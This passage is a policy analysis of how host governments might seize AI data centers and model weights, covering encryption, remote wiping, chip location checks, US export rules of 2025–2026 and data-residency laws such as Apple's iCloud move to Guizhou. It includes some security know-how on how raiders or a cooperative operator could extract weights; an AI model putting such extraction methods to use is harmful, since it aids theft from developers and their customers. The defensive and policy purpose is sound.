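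RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could build SL5 inference sites today with proven technology. The design uses one-way data links, software that rarely changes, and tight limits on who can enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security work, emergency work, and pilot projects, because the restrictions rule out most commercial services.

A high level on the scale is little evidence that weights are safe from seizure by the host state. Locked doors, vetted guards and entry logs count toward a high level, but a government with a court order or soldiers can take control of them all. The remaining protections are those that work without the cooperation of the data center's staff, such as encryption, keys held abroad and tamper-resistant hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank ways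 of protecting AI systems. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage first in importance and confidential computing fourth.

### The first minutes

If armed police enter a data center and the owner's security team abroad sees the alarm, the team can tell its key server to refuse all further requests from the site. No machine there can then unlock its disks after a restart. But the servers already running still have their keys, and the weights are in their GPU memory.

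The team must therefore also order those servers to erase their memory and shut down. The command takes seconds if the network is up. The owner loses little by erasing the weights at one site, since it has other copies and can reload them after a false alarm. A mistaken shutdown mostly harms customers, and the owner has to decide in advance who may cut off a country's hospitals and ministries at any hour.

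The raiders' best chance is to cut the network and leave the power on. If they also cut the power, the GPU memory loses its contents and only the encrypted disks remain. Soldiers who cut cables at random, as in Myanmar, could easily destroy the data their government wanted.

An owner can prepare for a lost connection by making keys expire. The servers must then renew them every few minutes, and they wipe themselves if they get no answer. A broken undersea cable would also trigger the wipe. But Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee that a program keeps running, so whoever controls the machine can stop any program at will, including the one that does the wiping. A timer inside the chip or in a tamper-resistant box would be harder to stop.

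None of these measures disables the hardware. Once the servers restart, the host can install its own software and run any models it can get, including publicly downloadable ones.

### Surprise raid, slow takeover and willing operator

What a host state gains from a surprise raid depends on how well the owner has prepared. If the owner used confidential computing, kept the keys abroad and rehearsed wiping the servers, the host would probably get only the hardware. Without confidential computing, administrators who cooperated, willingly or at gunpoint, could copy the weights in under an hour. The devices used in the 2025 attacks would be of limited use to the raiders, because fitting one generally means switching the server off. That erases its memory, and restarting it requires a fresh key that the owner would no longer send.

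A slow legal takeover usually gives the owner more time. While a bill goes through parliament or a regulator conducts proceedings, the company can withdraw its best models, weeks before anyone has authority over the site. The host can respond with a court order that forbids deletion. An executive in California may be willing to ignore the order, but the company's local manager could go to prison for that decision. The owner is safest if it removes the weights before such an order exists and ensures that no employee in the host country can release a key. The host can use the same weeks to buy spare parts and recruit engineers, so it may end up with a better-run cluster but fewer models.

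A cooperative local operator is the most dangerous of the three for the weights, because the owner sees no reason to stop sending keys. The operator's technicians open servers every day, so they can fit a device during a scheduled repair, restart the machine, and receive a new key when it passes attestation. The 2025 attacks suit this situation because they are cheap and quick, and at least one leaves no trace. This is the obvious method for a host state that gains from copying a model but not from seizing the site. It works best where the government already controls the operator.

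The owner can make these attacks harder by using its own staff for repairs, sealing the server cases, and refusing to release keys after any restart it did not schedule. If every technical measure fails, only models it never sent to the site are safe.

### Hardware that resists its holder

Several proposals would move the protection into the hardware, where it would work even if the network were cut and the operator were hostile. One is a tamper-proof "secure weight module", specialized hardware that would hold the weights and resist extraction. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth in importance. It is still being designed and developed. Some of the study's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing, though RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

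Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stronger version in which an enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one form of it in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They doubt that current AI chips could resist a well-resourced state.

An enclosure that destroys chips would deter a host from seizing servers more than encryption does, because the host could lose the hardware as well as the weights. But it could also destroy chips by accident. At the earlier estimate of about $71,000 per chip, including its share of the server, a fault that destroyed 1% of the chips at a 35,000-chip site would cost roughly $25 million. The host would also have to agree to the enclosure, and a government that wants reliable computing may not want machines designed to destroy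 themselves.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have concentrated on the simpler question of where each chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with its cryptographic identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 200 kilometers. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, but one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

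A smuggler can slow the chip's answer down but cannot speed it up. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the weak point, because someone who extracted it could have another device answer from the approved location. TEE.fail showed that similar keys can leak from server processors, though the team did not extract one from a GPU.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct BIS, the US export control agency, to require a way of locating exported AI chips. Inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip could meet the requirement, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private,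 but never in writing, that the company could meet them.

As of early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. Congress still had to vote on that bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia has already taken a partial step, saying on November 30 that it would require some AI cloud companies abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking chips' identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

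These checks would do little in a seizure, because a chip that a government takes over in Abu Dhabi stays there and its location report remains correct. They would help only if the host moved the chips or sold them abroad, so they would lower the chips' resale value. The act does not provide for switching a chip off.

Foster plans to propose that step in 2027. Under his plan, according to Infobae, advanced processors would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A seized chip could then stop working once its license lapsed, and it would lose most of its value to the host. Nvidia has long opposed such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could find, and that it would damage trust in US technology.

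Both objections have some force when the customer is a foreign government. Someone who stole a single signing key could shut down data centers in dozens of countries, including the home state's own. Buyers would also know that Washington could turn off their hospitals' computers in a trade dispute, and Chinese suppliers would point this out. But a host that depends on US chips already accepts that Washington can cut off the next shipment, and a remote switch would extend that dependence to the chips it has.

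### Running the cluster afterwards

A host that has working servers and readable weights still has to keep the servers running. Accelerators, power supplies, cooling pumps and network switches fail regularly in a large cluster, and the makers would stop sending replacements. The host could strip some machines to repair others, as airlines have done to keep aircraft flying without the makers' support. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a cluster of 35,000 would still have about 30,000 after three years. In Nvidia's rack-scale systems, however, 72 GPUs work as one unit, so a broken switch or a coolant leak can idle many healthy chips.

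If chip failures were the only loss, the hardware in the earlier example would be worth about $1.4 billion to the host over three years. Most of the difference between this and the earlier figure of $1.1 billion is due to the lack of software support and engineers.

Some of that software is difficult to replace. Gu and colleagues describe how Nvidia signs the firmware that starts its GPUs, and how the chips check the signature before running it. The host could keep using the installed version, but if it found a serious flaw, it could not write a working replacement. It could modify the parts of the driver that Nvidia publishes as open source. Newer models may need newer software, and the host would have to adapt those models itself or get updates through third parties.

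People may be the hardest asset for a host state to seize. RAND observes that a company can gather its weights on guarded servers, but that its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. The host would get a finished model without most of the knowledge needed to build its successor. It would also need engineers who can keep thousands of linked GPUs busy. Foreign staff could leave, and US sanctions might end the careers of local staff who stayed anywhere but in the host state.

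## US export rules on chips and weights held abroad, 2025–2026

The chips in a seized data center would still fall under US export law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, apply to US-origin goods, software and technology wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made items with more than a small share of US content, and certain items made abroad with US technology or equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The last category matters for Nvidia's chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

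An export leaves the United States. A re-export goes from one foreign country to another, for example when a distributor in Singapore ships servers to Johor. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, for example when a company in Abu Dhabi sells its servers to a neighbor, even if they stay in the same rack. Whether any of these needs a license depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the use.

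### Is a seizure a transfer?

When a host state takes over a data center, the chips get a new end user in the same country. The EAR's definition of a transfer does not mention sale, title or consent, so its wording covers a forced taking, although the drafters were evidently thinking of trade.

Identifying the transferor is harder. Whoever makes the transfer must get the license, and a company has not transferred anything if soldiers seize its servers. The obvious transferor is then the government that seized them. The EAR define a "person" broadly enough to include governments and their agencies, so a ministry can break the rules, at least formally.

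If the operator obeys a court order and hands over the servers, it looks more like the transferor. Under the EAR, complying with foreign law does not relieve anyone of US requirements. Handing over passwords can also require a license. Under the "access information" section of BIS's *Interactive EAR*, a person who knowingly gives somebody the means to read controlled technology needs the same license as for sending the technology itself.

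A host state could also nationalize the local company that holds the servers and leave the servers where they are. The end user would then be the same company with a new shareholder. BIS often considers a company's ultimate parent, but a change of parent is not clearly a change of end user, so a legally well-advised government might choose this route.

### What a penalty can do to a government

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty for a violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The chips and servers at the 100 MW site in the earlier example cost about $2.5 billion, so the civil penalty could in theory reach $5 billion. A foreign government would be unlikely to pay it. BIS cannot collect in that government's own country,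 and state immunity would hinder most attempts to collect elsewhere.

The violation matters more for its effect on third parties. The EAR prohibit anyone from buying, using, financing, moving or servicing an item that they know was exported or transferred illegally. A repair firm in Germany or a bank in London would risk its own access to US technology by helping the host run the cluster. BIS can also add the ministry to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a license to receive US items, and then refuse the licenses. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said that it could use Entity List designations and import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

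Measures like these would cause the lost chip supply and servicing that made up $5.3 billion of the host's $8.3 billion loss in the earlier calculation. Washington could impose many of them by changing its rules, even without a violation. But a violation makes the ban on servicing automatic and gives allied governments a legal reason to cooperate.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

All of this presupposes that the transfer needed a license. In the UAE it may not have. The rule that freed G42 from individual chip licenses took effect on July 10, 2026, and it gives the whole country much easier access to US technology, including military items. The official text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, still requires a license for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE or transferred within it. The requirement falls away if the final recipient and every end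 user are on a list of approved entities, which has three parts:

- **Government agencies.** The approval covers all agencies of the UAE government, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, and has no end date. It does not extend to state-owned corporations, or to the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- **Two Emirati companies.** G42's temporary approval, described earlier, also covers its cloud business, Core42, and expires on April 6, 2027. The rule does not define the "U.S. companies" that both must become by then to avoid a new application.
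- **Eight US companies and their subsidiaries.** These are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund.

If the UAE Ministry of Defense seized the chips in the Stargate UAE halls and used them itself, the rule as written would require no license, because the transfer would be within the UAE and the only end user would be a listed agency. This is an inference from the text, not an official position. The rule does not mention seizure, and BIS presumably did not have it in mind, but the exception depends on who receives the chips and includes no condition about the previous holder's consent.

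The main limit on this inference is part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular uses and users. Under the rule, a place on the list does not override those restrictions. The ministry would therefore need a license to use the chips for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work. Part 744 also has sections on military and military-intelligence users, as BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) shows, but these apply mainly to listed countries such as China and Russia. The July rule also lifted some missile-related restrictions on the UAE. An ordinary Emirati military use, such as logistics or code-writing, would probably be allowed under part 744.

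G42 received its first chips under individual licenses with security and reporting conditions, which may still apply to those chips. Seizing them could therefore violate the license conditions, even though seizing newer chips would not violate any.

The exclusion of contractors may cause the ministry more trouble. A contractor or a state-owned company would most likely supply the cluster's engineers. If the contractor only maintains the machines, the ministry can argue that it remains the sole end user. If the ministry gives the chips to a state-owned company to run as a business, the company is an end user not on the list, and the transfer needs a license. However, BIS reviews UAE applications with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

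If the ministry broke no rule by taking the chips, the ban on servicing illegally transferred items would not apply. Nvidia could keep supplying firmware, and foreign engineers could keep repairing the racks, until Washington changed the law. Washington could do that quickly, because export control rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment period. The July rule took effect on the day BIS filed it. BIS could remove the government agencies from the list just as quickly. Their removal would cut off new shipments and make any later transfer illegal, but it would be hard to apply to a transfer that had already taken place.

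The approval makes sense because the United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and wants Emirati forces to work with American equipment. But if G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the Emirati army will be able to get new AI chips more easily than the company that built the campus.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Four months later BIS issued a much broader rule, which took effect on November 19. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. It mainly targets rented computing. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best US chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

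The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip,

TPP = 2 × R × L

where R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, in any foreign country, that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

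National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates the threshold into 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s. Those 223 chips would be about 0.6% of the capacity of a site with 35,000 B300-class chips. Splitting the work between buildings does not keep an operator under the threshold, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share workloads.

The part of the rule that matters most for a seizure covers changes of use after export. If a data center starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies, even years after the chips arrived, the owner or operator must first get authorization, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The duty applies whether or not the holder of the chips took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*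 (2026). A government that seized a cluster therefore could not avoid this duty on the grounds that it had no agreement with Nvidia.

The new control is in part 744, so it also applies to the UAE agencies that BIS approved in July. The Emirati ministry in the example could keep the cluster for its own use, but it would need a license to rent more than 223 of the B300s to a Chinese company, as would a friendly operator. Data centers that already served Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as in online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

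The rule also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. A US company in Johor can therefore hold its chips without a license. If Malaysia seized them, the Malaysian government would become the end user, the exemption would no longer apply, and the transfer would need a license, which BIS would consider case by case.

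The legal position of a host that takes US-owned chips thus depends heavily on where they are housed. The table below applies the rules in force in early December 2026 to a few possible takers. It covers part 744 only in the last row and is based on reading "transfer" to include seizure, which BIS has not confirmed.

| Who ends up with the chips | License needed? | How BIS would review an application |
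|---|---|---|
| A UAE ministry or the UAE armed forces | No | – |
| A UAE state-owned company that is not on the list | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| The Malaysian, Indonesian, Singaporean, Thai or Brazilian government | Yes | Case by case |
| The Saudi government | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| The French government | No | – |
| Any host that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes | Case by case |

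BIS wrote these rules to stop chips from reaching China, and the rows differ according to how much it trusts each country to help. These differences are weak evidence of how likely a government is to seize an American company's servers. A presumption of approval would not last long after a hostile seizure, since BIS can still refuse individual applications.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS may not have had the power to issue all of this. For years it had told cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed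 the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law.

BIS now says that an operator that switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one has made a transfer (in-country), even if the chips never leave the building. BIS has long had the power to control in-country transfers, and it describes the new control as "a logical extension" of the old ones. It also interprets a 2023 control as having always covered data centers where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies that violated that control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and a company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument in court.

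A court ruling against BIS would affect only some seizures. If soldiers or a ministry take possession of the servers, the hardware has a new end user, and the US government can call that a transfer without relying on the disputed theory that BIS may control how chips are used after export. If the host state leaves the servers with the operator but orders it to serve different customers, as it could under an emergency law, only the use has changed. The prohibition would then depend on BIS's power over use after export, which WilmerHale finds unclear.

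### Closed weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

None of these chip rules controls the model weights on the servers, but an earlier rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, did. It created an export category, 4E091, for models that took at least 10^26 operations to train and were closed, meaning that their developers did not publish the weights. A closed model was exempt if it took fewer operations to train than a model whose weights were already published, so the threshold would have risen as developers published the weights of models that took more operations to train. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon.

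Companies would have needed a license to send such weights to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 foreign destinations with a presumption of approval, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Applications for other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule had exceptions for trusted companies, but Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes strict security conditions for weights stored abroad as one of the rule's aims.

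Such a rule would have still applied to the weights after a host state seized them. Taking them would have been a transfer of controlled technology, and selling a copy to another country would have been a re-export. The rule also covered weights that were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise modified on US-controlled chips abroad, so a stolen model would have remained subject to US law even if the host adapted it on the seized cluster. The rule would not have stopped the copying, but anyone who later bought or ran the model would have risked US penalties.

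The rule never operated. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, but left the text in the regulations for 18 months. National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that the Commerce Department could have revived the weights control without a new rule or a notice. The November 2026 rule ended that possibility by removing category 4E091, and with it the provision for weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It also removed the rule that sorted countries into tiers and the special approval program for data centers. BIS kept the provision that brings foreign-made AI chips under the EAR, a license exception for chip manufacturing, and its general program for approved foreign buyers.

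Closed weights now have no export category of their own. They probably fall into the EAR's catch-all category, whose items usually need a license only for embargoed countries and for the users and uses restricted by part 744. A host state that seized an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi could therefore keep it, and might be able to give a copy to a friendly neighbor, without breaking any rule specific to weights. Passing it to the Chinese army would still be illegal. OpenAI would have claims under copyright and trade secret law, though it might have to bring them in the host state's courts.

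The US government can still attach conditions about model weights to a chip license. In January 2026 it allowed some sales of H200-class chips to China only if the cloud companies receiving them promised not to transfer weights trained on them. It cannot use this method where the chips need no license, as is now the case for the approved entities in the UAE.

### The letter of June 12

The US government can also control a model without publishing a rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required an export license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Anthropic then switched both models off for everybody, as mentioned at the start. On June 26 a further letter exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards,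 while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions later that month.

According to National Law Review, the department reportedly based the letter on the Export Control Reform Act and the part 744 controls on military-intelligence uses. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk, it can notify a single company that it needs a license, without issuing a public rule. It had done this in April 2025, when a letter stopped Nvidia's H20 chip sales to China and led the company to write off $5.5 billion.

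It is not public whether the June letter mentioned weights stored abroad. Such a letter can cover weights abroad as long as the developer controls them. If Anthropic had been serving Fable 5 from a data center in Malaysia, it would have had to stop serving foreign customers from there too, since they were foreign persons regardless of the server's location. US-origin weights remain subject to the EAR abroad, so BIS could also send a letter to the foreign company that runs the servers.

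Once a host government has its own readable copy of the weights, a BIS letter to the developer would not stop the government from using them, and the government could ignore a letter addressed to it. BIS would do better to write to the companies the host still needs, such as Nvidia or a US cloud provider, and forbid them to support the seized site. It could do so within hours, and this may be its quickest legal response in a case like the UAE's, where the seizure itself might break no rule.

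The same power gives a host a reason to act before Washington does. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". If that happened, the host country's hospitals and ministries would lose the service while the weights were still on servers within its borders. An owner ordered to cut off foreign users should probably erase its foreign copies at the same time or, better, before it announces anything.

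### A tax on building abroad

The US government could also try to keep the servers in the United States. On November 20, 2026, the day after the remote access rule took effect, President Trump said at a White House news conference that companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". According to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. He singled out a proposed data center in Finland and said his administration would not allow it.

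He explained that otherwise "China will take all of them". This more likely means that China would attract the projects, and with them the jobs and the lead in AI, than that it would seize American data centers abroad or gain control of them through friendly governments. The rest of his remarks were about keeping data centers and jobs in the United States and staying ahead of China. Neither Mollman nor Bragg's *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026) reports that he mentioned a host government taking anything. Fear of a Chinese seizure would also make little sense in Finland, which is a NATO member.

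Trump did not explain how the tax would work, when it would start or which companies would pay it. Bragg points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress or use existing executive powers. It was unclear in early December whether the White House had taken the idea any further.

The threatened tax would make it more expensive for American companies to own servers abroad, while the administration's own export rules make it easier. The July rule lets eight US companies bring chips into the UAE without a license, and the November rule exempts US-owned data centers in Malaysia and four other countries from a requirement that local competitors must meet.

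A tax on US companies that build data centers might not apply to Stargate UAE, because the Emirati company G42 is building and paying for its data halls. If other companies copied that arrangement to avoid the tax, more American models would run in buildings owned by someone in the host country.

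## Data-residency laws: Apple's iCloud move to Guizhou

Many host states have data-residency laws, which require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, usually on grounds of privacy or national security. These laws don't take anything from the company, but they can bring servers, local staff and encryption keys within reach of the host's police. The best-documented case is Apple's iCloud service in China, which holds customers' photos, messages and backups, not model weights.

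### How the data and the keys moved

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on June 1, 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. This requirement was Article 37 of the original law and is Article 39 of the amended text, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The article does not require a Chinese company to run the servers, but Apple said that other recent laws did, according to The Daily Star's *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*.

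Apple had kept some users' data on servers of the state-owned China Telecom since 2014. Fortune (2014) reported that Apple encrypted the data and said China Telecom could not read it. The encryption keys stayed in the United States, so a Chinese agency that wanted readable files had to go through the US legal system.

The New York Times' *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021) describes how that changed. Apple's China team warned chief executive Tim Cook that the government could shut down iCloud if the company did not comply with the new law. Cook agreed to move the data. Apple wanted to keep the keys in the United States, Chinese officials wanted them in China, and an initial agreement deliberately left the matter vague. Eight months after the law took effect, the keys were being moved to China. This surprised at least two Apple executives who had worked on the talks, and the newspaper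 could not establish what had changed.

On February 28, 2018, Apple handed its mainland Chinese iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Customers could close their accounts, but Apple said more than 99.9% stayed, according to MacRumors (2018). That summer GCBD moved the data to China Telecom's cloud storage business.

### What Apple kept and what reporters found

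Apple said at the handover that it would keep control of the encryption keys, that it had built no backdoors, and that it would answer legal requests about individual users but never hand over data in bulk. The New York Times checked these claims against internal documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees. It reported that GCBD's staff physically controlled the servers, that Apple's engineers mostly monitored them from abroad, and that the keys were in the same data centers as the data. Elsewhere Apple kept such keys in devices made by the French company Thales, but China would not approve those, so Apple designed its own. The documents showed that Apple planned to base them on an older version of the iPhone's software and cheap hardware meant for the Apple TV. Apple replied that some of this information was out of date and that its Chinese data centers had its most advanced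 protections.

Both accounts can be true. Apple's software may be the only software that uses the keys, while employees of a state company have physical access to the machine that holds them. The documents showed that this arrangement would make it easier for the Chinese government to obtain data, but not that it had obtained any this way.

Chinese authorities can also request data from GCBD, which is now the legal provider of the service and whose terms allow it to see and disclose what customers store. US law bars American companies from giving such data to Chinese police, but Apple believes it is shielded from that law because the requests go to GCBD. According to Amnesty International's *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018), GCBD has few, if any, legal ways to refuse the requests.

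Disclosure appears to have grown, according to Apple's own figures. Apple gave Chinese authorities no iCloud content in the three years before the law, and did so in nine cases in the three years after. In the second half of 2024, it provided content in response to 103 of 468 account requests from mainland China. In the second half of 2025, it did so for 293 of 441 and challenged only three. Germany made 3,121 requests in that later period and got content in two cases. The Chinese numbers may exclude requests that went to GCBD, so the true total could be higher. Local hosting is not the only explanation for a high figure, since Brazil got content in 1,942 cases.

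China gained control of the iCloud data without seizing it. The residency rule required the data to be stored in China, the cloud rules put a provincial government's company in charge of it, and Apple agreed to store the encryption keys there too because it depended on the Chinese market. The keys probably mattered most, since a state company already held encrypted files from 2014 to 2018, but the Chinese authorities still had to go through an American court to read them.

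Chinese users can now keep the keys for most of their iCloud data only on their devices by turning on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting included in GCBD's terms. Apple says the setting is available everywhere except the United Kingdom, where it withdrew the option in 2025 after the British government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. A model developer cannot protect its model this way, because an inference server has to decrypt its files to use them, while a storage server does not.

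### What residency laws say about weights

Residency laws mostly concern information about people, and legislators wrote many of them before model weights had much value. The table compares four regimes.

| Regime | Data covered | Must it stay in the country? | Does the rule cover weights? | Powers of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Personal information and "important data" held by critical infrastructure operators | Yes, unless a security assessment permits export | Possibly, as "important data" | Network operators must assist police and security agencies |
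| Saudi Arabia | Personal data | Yes, with conditional exceptions | Only if they contain personal data | Companies may disclose data to public bodies for security or court purposes |
| India | Payment data, and personal data that the government specifies | Yes, for those categories | Only if they contain such data | The government can order access to any stored information, including decryption |
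| European Union | Personal data | No, but transfers abroad need a legal basis | Only if they contain personal data | Courts can order providers to produce data; the European Commission can request access to models |

The Saudi entry on storage is based on Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025), which calls the country's data-localization requirement strict. The UAE has no comparable general rule, but a 2019 law requires health data to stay in the country, and its financial free zones have their own data laws. India's newer restriction comes from rules published in November 2025 and applies only to companies the government designates as significant.

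Regulators disagree about whether model weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data as such, because its parameters are not records about anybody. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model, because some models reproduce personal details from their training data. The question is unlikely to arise in Riyadh or Mumbai for a general model trained in California, but it might for a copy that a bank has fine-tuned on its customers' records.

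In China the doubt is about "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy or public health. DLA Piper (2026) calls this definition notoriously broad. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they hold any important data. If a regulator agrees that they do, they need annual audits, as well as official approval to send the data abroad. Several free trade zones now publish more specific lists. Beijing's list, which the city extended to its whole territory in May 2026, includes AI training data. DLA Piper does not mention any list that includes model weights.

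China is now proposing to control weights directly through export law. A draft catalogue of October 2026 would restrict exports of the weights and source code of the most capable models, and would count deploying such a model abroad as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The thresholds include two trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten, and 10^26 training operations, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The US weights control that BIS deleted a month later used the same 10^26 figure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register such exports since October 16, even before the catalogue is final.

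The draft mainly covers Chinese models going abroad, but accounts of it also mention models trained on important data. A foreign company that fine-tuned a large model on such data in China might therefore need permission to take the result home. Chinese companies that run their own data centers abroad would get automatic licenses, which gives them a reason to own data centers rather than rent space in them.

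None of the four regimes' data laws requires a company to keep its encryption keys in the country. Apple moved its keys because of negotiations and because China has to approve the encryption technology used there. A developer could therefore comply with all four regimes' data laws and still keep the keys to its weights in its home country, unless an official asked for something else.

Laws that give the state access to data threaten weights more than residency rules do. Article 30 of the Chinese law requires network operators to give police and security agencies "technical support and assistance", and this is not limited to customers' data. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act covers any information stored in any computer, and someone who refuses to help decrypt it can go to prison for seven years. That wording covers model weights as well as emails, although the government must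 still cite a ground such as national security or the investigation of a crime. A data embassy, which puts a data center under another country's legal protection, is one of the few ways to escape such powers.

### Do residency rules bring weights in anyway?

A data-residency law may lead companies to store model weights in a country even if it never mentions weights. If a hospital's records cannot leave the country and the hospital wants a model to read them, the simplest solution is to run the model there. OpenAI's in-country service in the UAE also put copies of its weights there, though the service is optional and the UAE has no general residency law. Customers' preferences and sector rules seem to have been enough reason to offer it.

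How strongly a data-residency law pulls model weights into a country depends on whether it restricts storage or processing. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India, but they may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within a day. A bank could use a model in Virginia on those terms, and the weights would never enter India. The EU's rules also let companies process most personal data abroad if they have a legal basis for the transfer. A developer has to choose between hosting its weights in the country and forgoing customers there only when a rule stops the data from crossing the border at all.

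The developer then has several options besides sending its best model:

- **A weaker model.** The local site gets an older model, or one that anybody can download, and the host gains little by taking it. OpenAI started this way in the UAE. Customers may not accept this for long if their foreign competitors have something better.
- **Cleaned data.** The customer removes names and other identifying details and sends the rest abroad. This works for a contract or a piece of code, but less well for a medical history, which may identify the patient without a name.
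- **A divided model.** The local site runs the first few layers of the network and sends the intermediate numbers to servers in the home state, which hold the remaining weights.
- **No service.** OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, for reasons that go beyond data law. One of the world's strictest residency regimes has therefore not brought their weights into the country.

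Distance is the main problem with dividing a model. A model produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token would require a round trip between the two parts. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from the data centers of Virginia, so a round trip through optical fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds. For an answer of 500 tokens, that adds 55 seconds. Sending the whole question abroad and getting the whole answer back adds about a tenth of a second. A regulator might also object that somebody could reconstruct the customer's text from the intermediate numbers sent between the parts.

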